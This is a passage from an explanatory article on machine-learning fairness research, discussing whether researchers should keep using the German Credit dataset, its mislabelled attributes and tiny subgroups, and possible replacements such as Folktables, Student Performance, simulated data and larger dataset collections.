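Someone still has to decide which choices are reasonable, but researchers don't have to do this alone. One study in Simson's doctoral thesis, *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (2026), asked laypeople how to design such a system. Their choices generally led to fair and accurate models, and were particularly good at preventing the removal of small groups.

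### Should researchers drop German Credit?

Critics say German Credit is old, artificially sampled and widely misunderstood. Fabris and colleagues advise scepticism towards broad claims about the real world that rest on German Credit, Adult or COMPAS. Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, describe an "emerging consensus" that researchers should avoid all three as benchmarks unless they can justify using them. They left German Credit out of their experiment because its protected attribute, sex, is impossible to recover. That is a good reason not to use sex as the protected attribute, but the dataset also records age.

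Even if there is a consensus against using German Credit, many researchers still use it, and new papers using it appeared throughout 2025 and 2026. In the 2023 conference papers that Simson, Fabris and Kern checked, it accounted for four of 64 dataset uses (6%), compared with 26 of 280 (9%) in the earlier papers. With only four uses, the fall could easily be due to chance.

Fabris and colleagues suggest that researchers use these datasets because influential early papers did, and because a familiar dataset reassures readers that nobody made up the data to suit the algorithm. German Credit is also attractive because it comes from a real bank, its groups have different base rates, and the file needs almost no cleaning. Elstner and Potthast chose it over Adult and COMPAS because it has a single real-world task and a manageable number of features. They also cite its clear encoding, but only the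 corrected version is clearly encoded.

Comparison with earlier work is a weaker reason to keep using an old benchmark than it seems. If half of the earlier experiments don't give enough information about their features, and many of the rest use different groups or measures, a new result can be validly compared with few of those from the past 20 years. Researchers usually have to rerun the older methods themselves, which they could do on any dataset.

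Using German Credit only to test a method is easier to defend, depending on the claim. Hertweck and Räz, who present their work as a proof of concept, found that training a model to satisfy statistical parity also moved it closer to equalized odds, as their mathematics had suggested. A mislabelled sex column doesn't undermine that result. They also trained models so that people with the same prediction had similar outcomes in both groups. This seemed to improve equalized odds on German Credit but not on Adult or COMPAS. A result that appears in only one dataset depends on something in that dataset, so readers need to know who is in its groups.

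The defence is weakest for studies that ask people to judge fairness. *I think this is fair* (2025) chose German Credit because people without AI training can understand a loan decision. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) used it with 18 participants and lists age, gender and foreign worker status as the attributes experts usually consider. Participants in such studies reason about what the groups mean, but the file doesn't distinguish women from men, and the Statlog table swaps the labels for foreign workers and everyone else.

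The groups are also tiny. The 2026 study set aside 20% of the data, or 200 loans, for testing. On average, about seven of these would belong to the 37 borrowers in the smaller foreign worker category, and fewer than one of the seven would be a bad loan. *I think this is fair* describes being able to show participants group differences from 0% to 100% as useful. In a group this small, a single borrower can produce a difference of 100% in the false positive rate.

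### Replacements and their limits

The most successful replacement so far is Folktables, a family of datasets built from recent US census surveys to replace Adult. By 2023 it had ten uses in the conference papers, second only to Adult's 13. Many researchers have added Folktables without dropping Adult. Folktables isn't a substitute for German Credit, since its tasks include predicting income, employment and travel time, but not repayment.

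Legast and colleagues looked for a European replacement that was open, tabular and no more than 25 years old, with a label that is clearly good or bad for the person. A search engine with more than 200 fairness datasets gave them 22 candidates, three of them European. One was too old and another required permission to use. That left Student Performance, which covers pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools. The version they tested has 649 rows, fewer than German Credit. An ordinary model showed almost no gap between girls and boys, which leaves a mitigation method little to correct. The model showed a clear gap by age, but older pupils have often repeated a year, and past failure may be a legitimate predictor of exam results.

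Simulated data is another option. According to Fabris and colleagues, Bao and colleagues recommend well-designed simulations. No lending dataset records which rejected applicants would have repaid, but in a simulation the researcher knows this. However, the researcher also decides how the groups differ, and could choose differences that favor the new method being tested.

Many researchers recommend using more datasets instead of finding one perfect replacement. Hirzel and Feffer suggest using at least 20 per paper. FairGround offers ready-made collections, but one collection of 22 datasets includes three versions of the same 1,000 German loans. The selection software includes each dataset only once, but it counts each version as a separate dataset.
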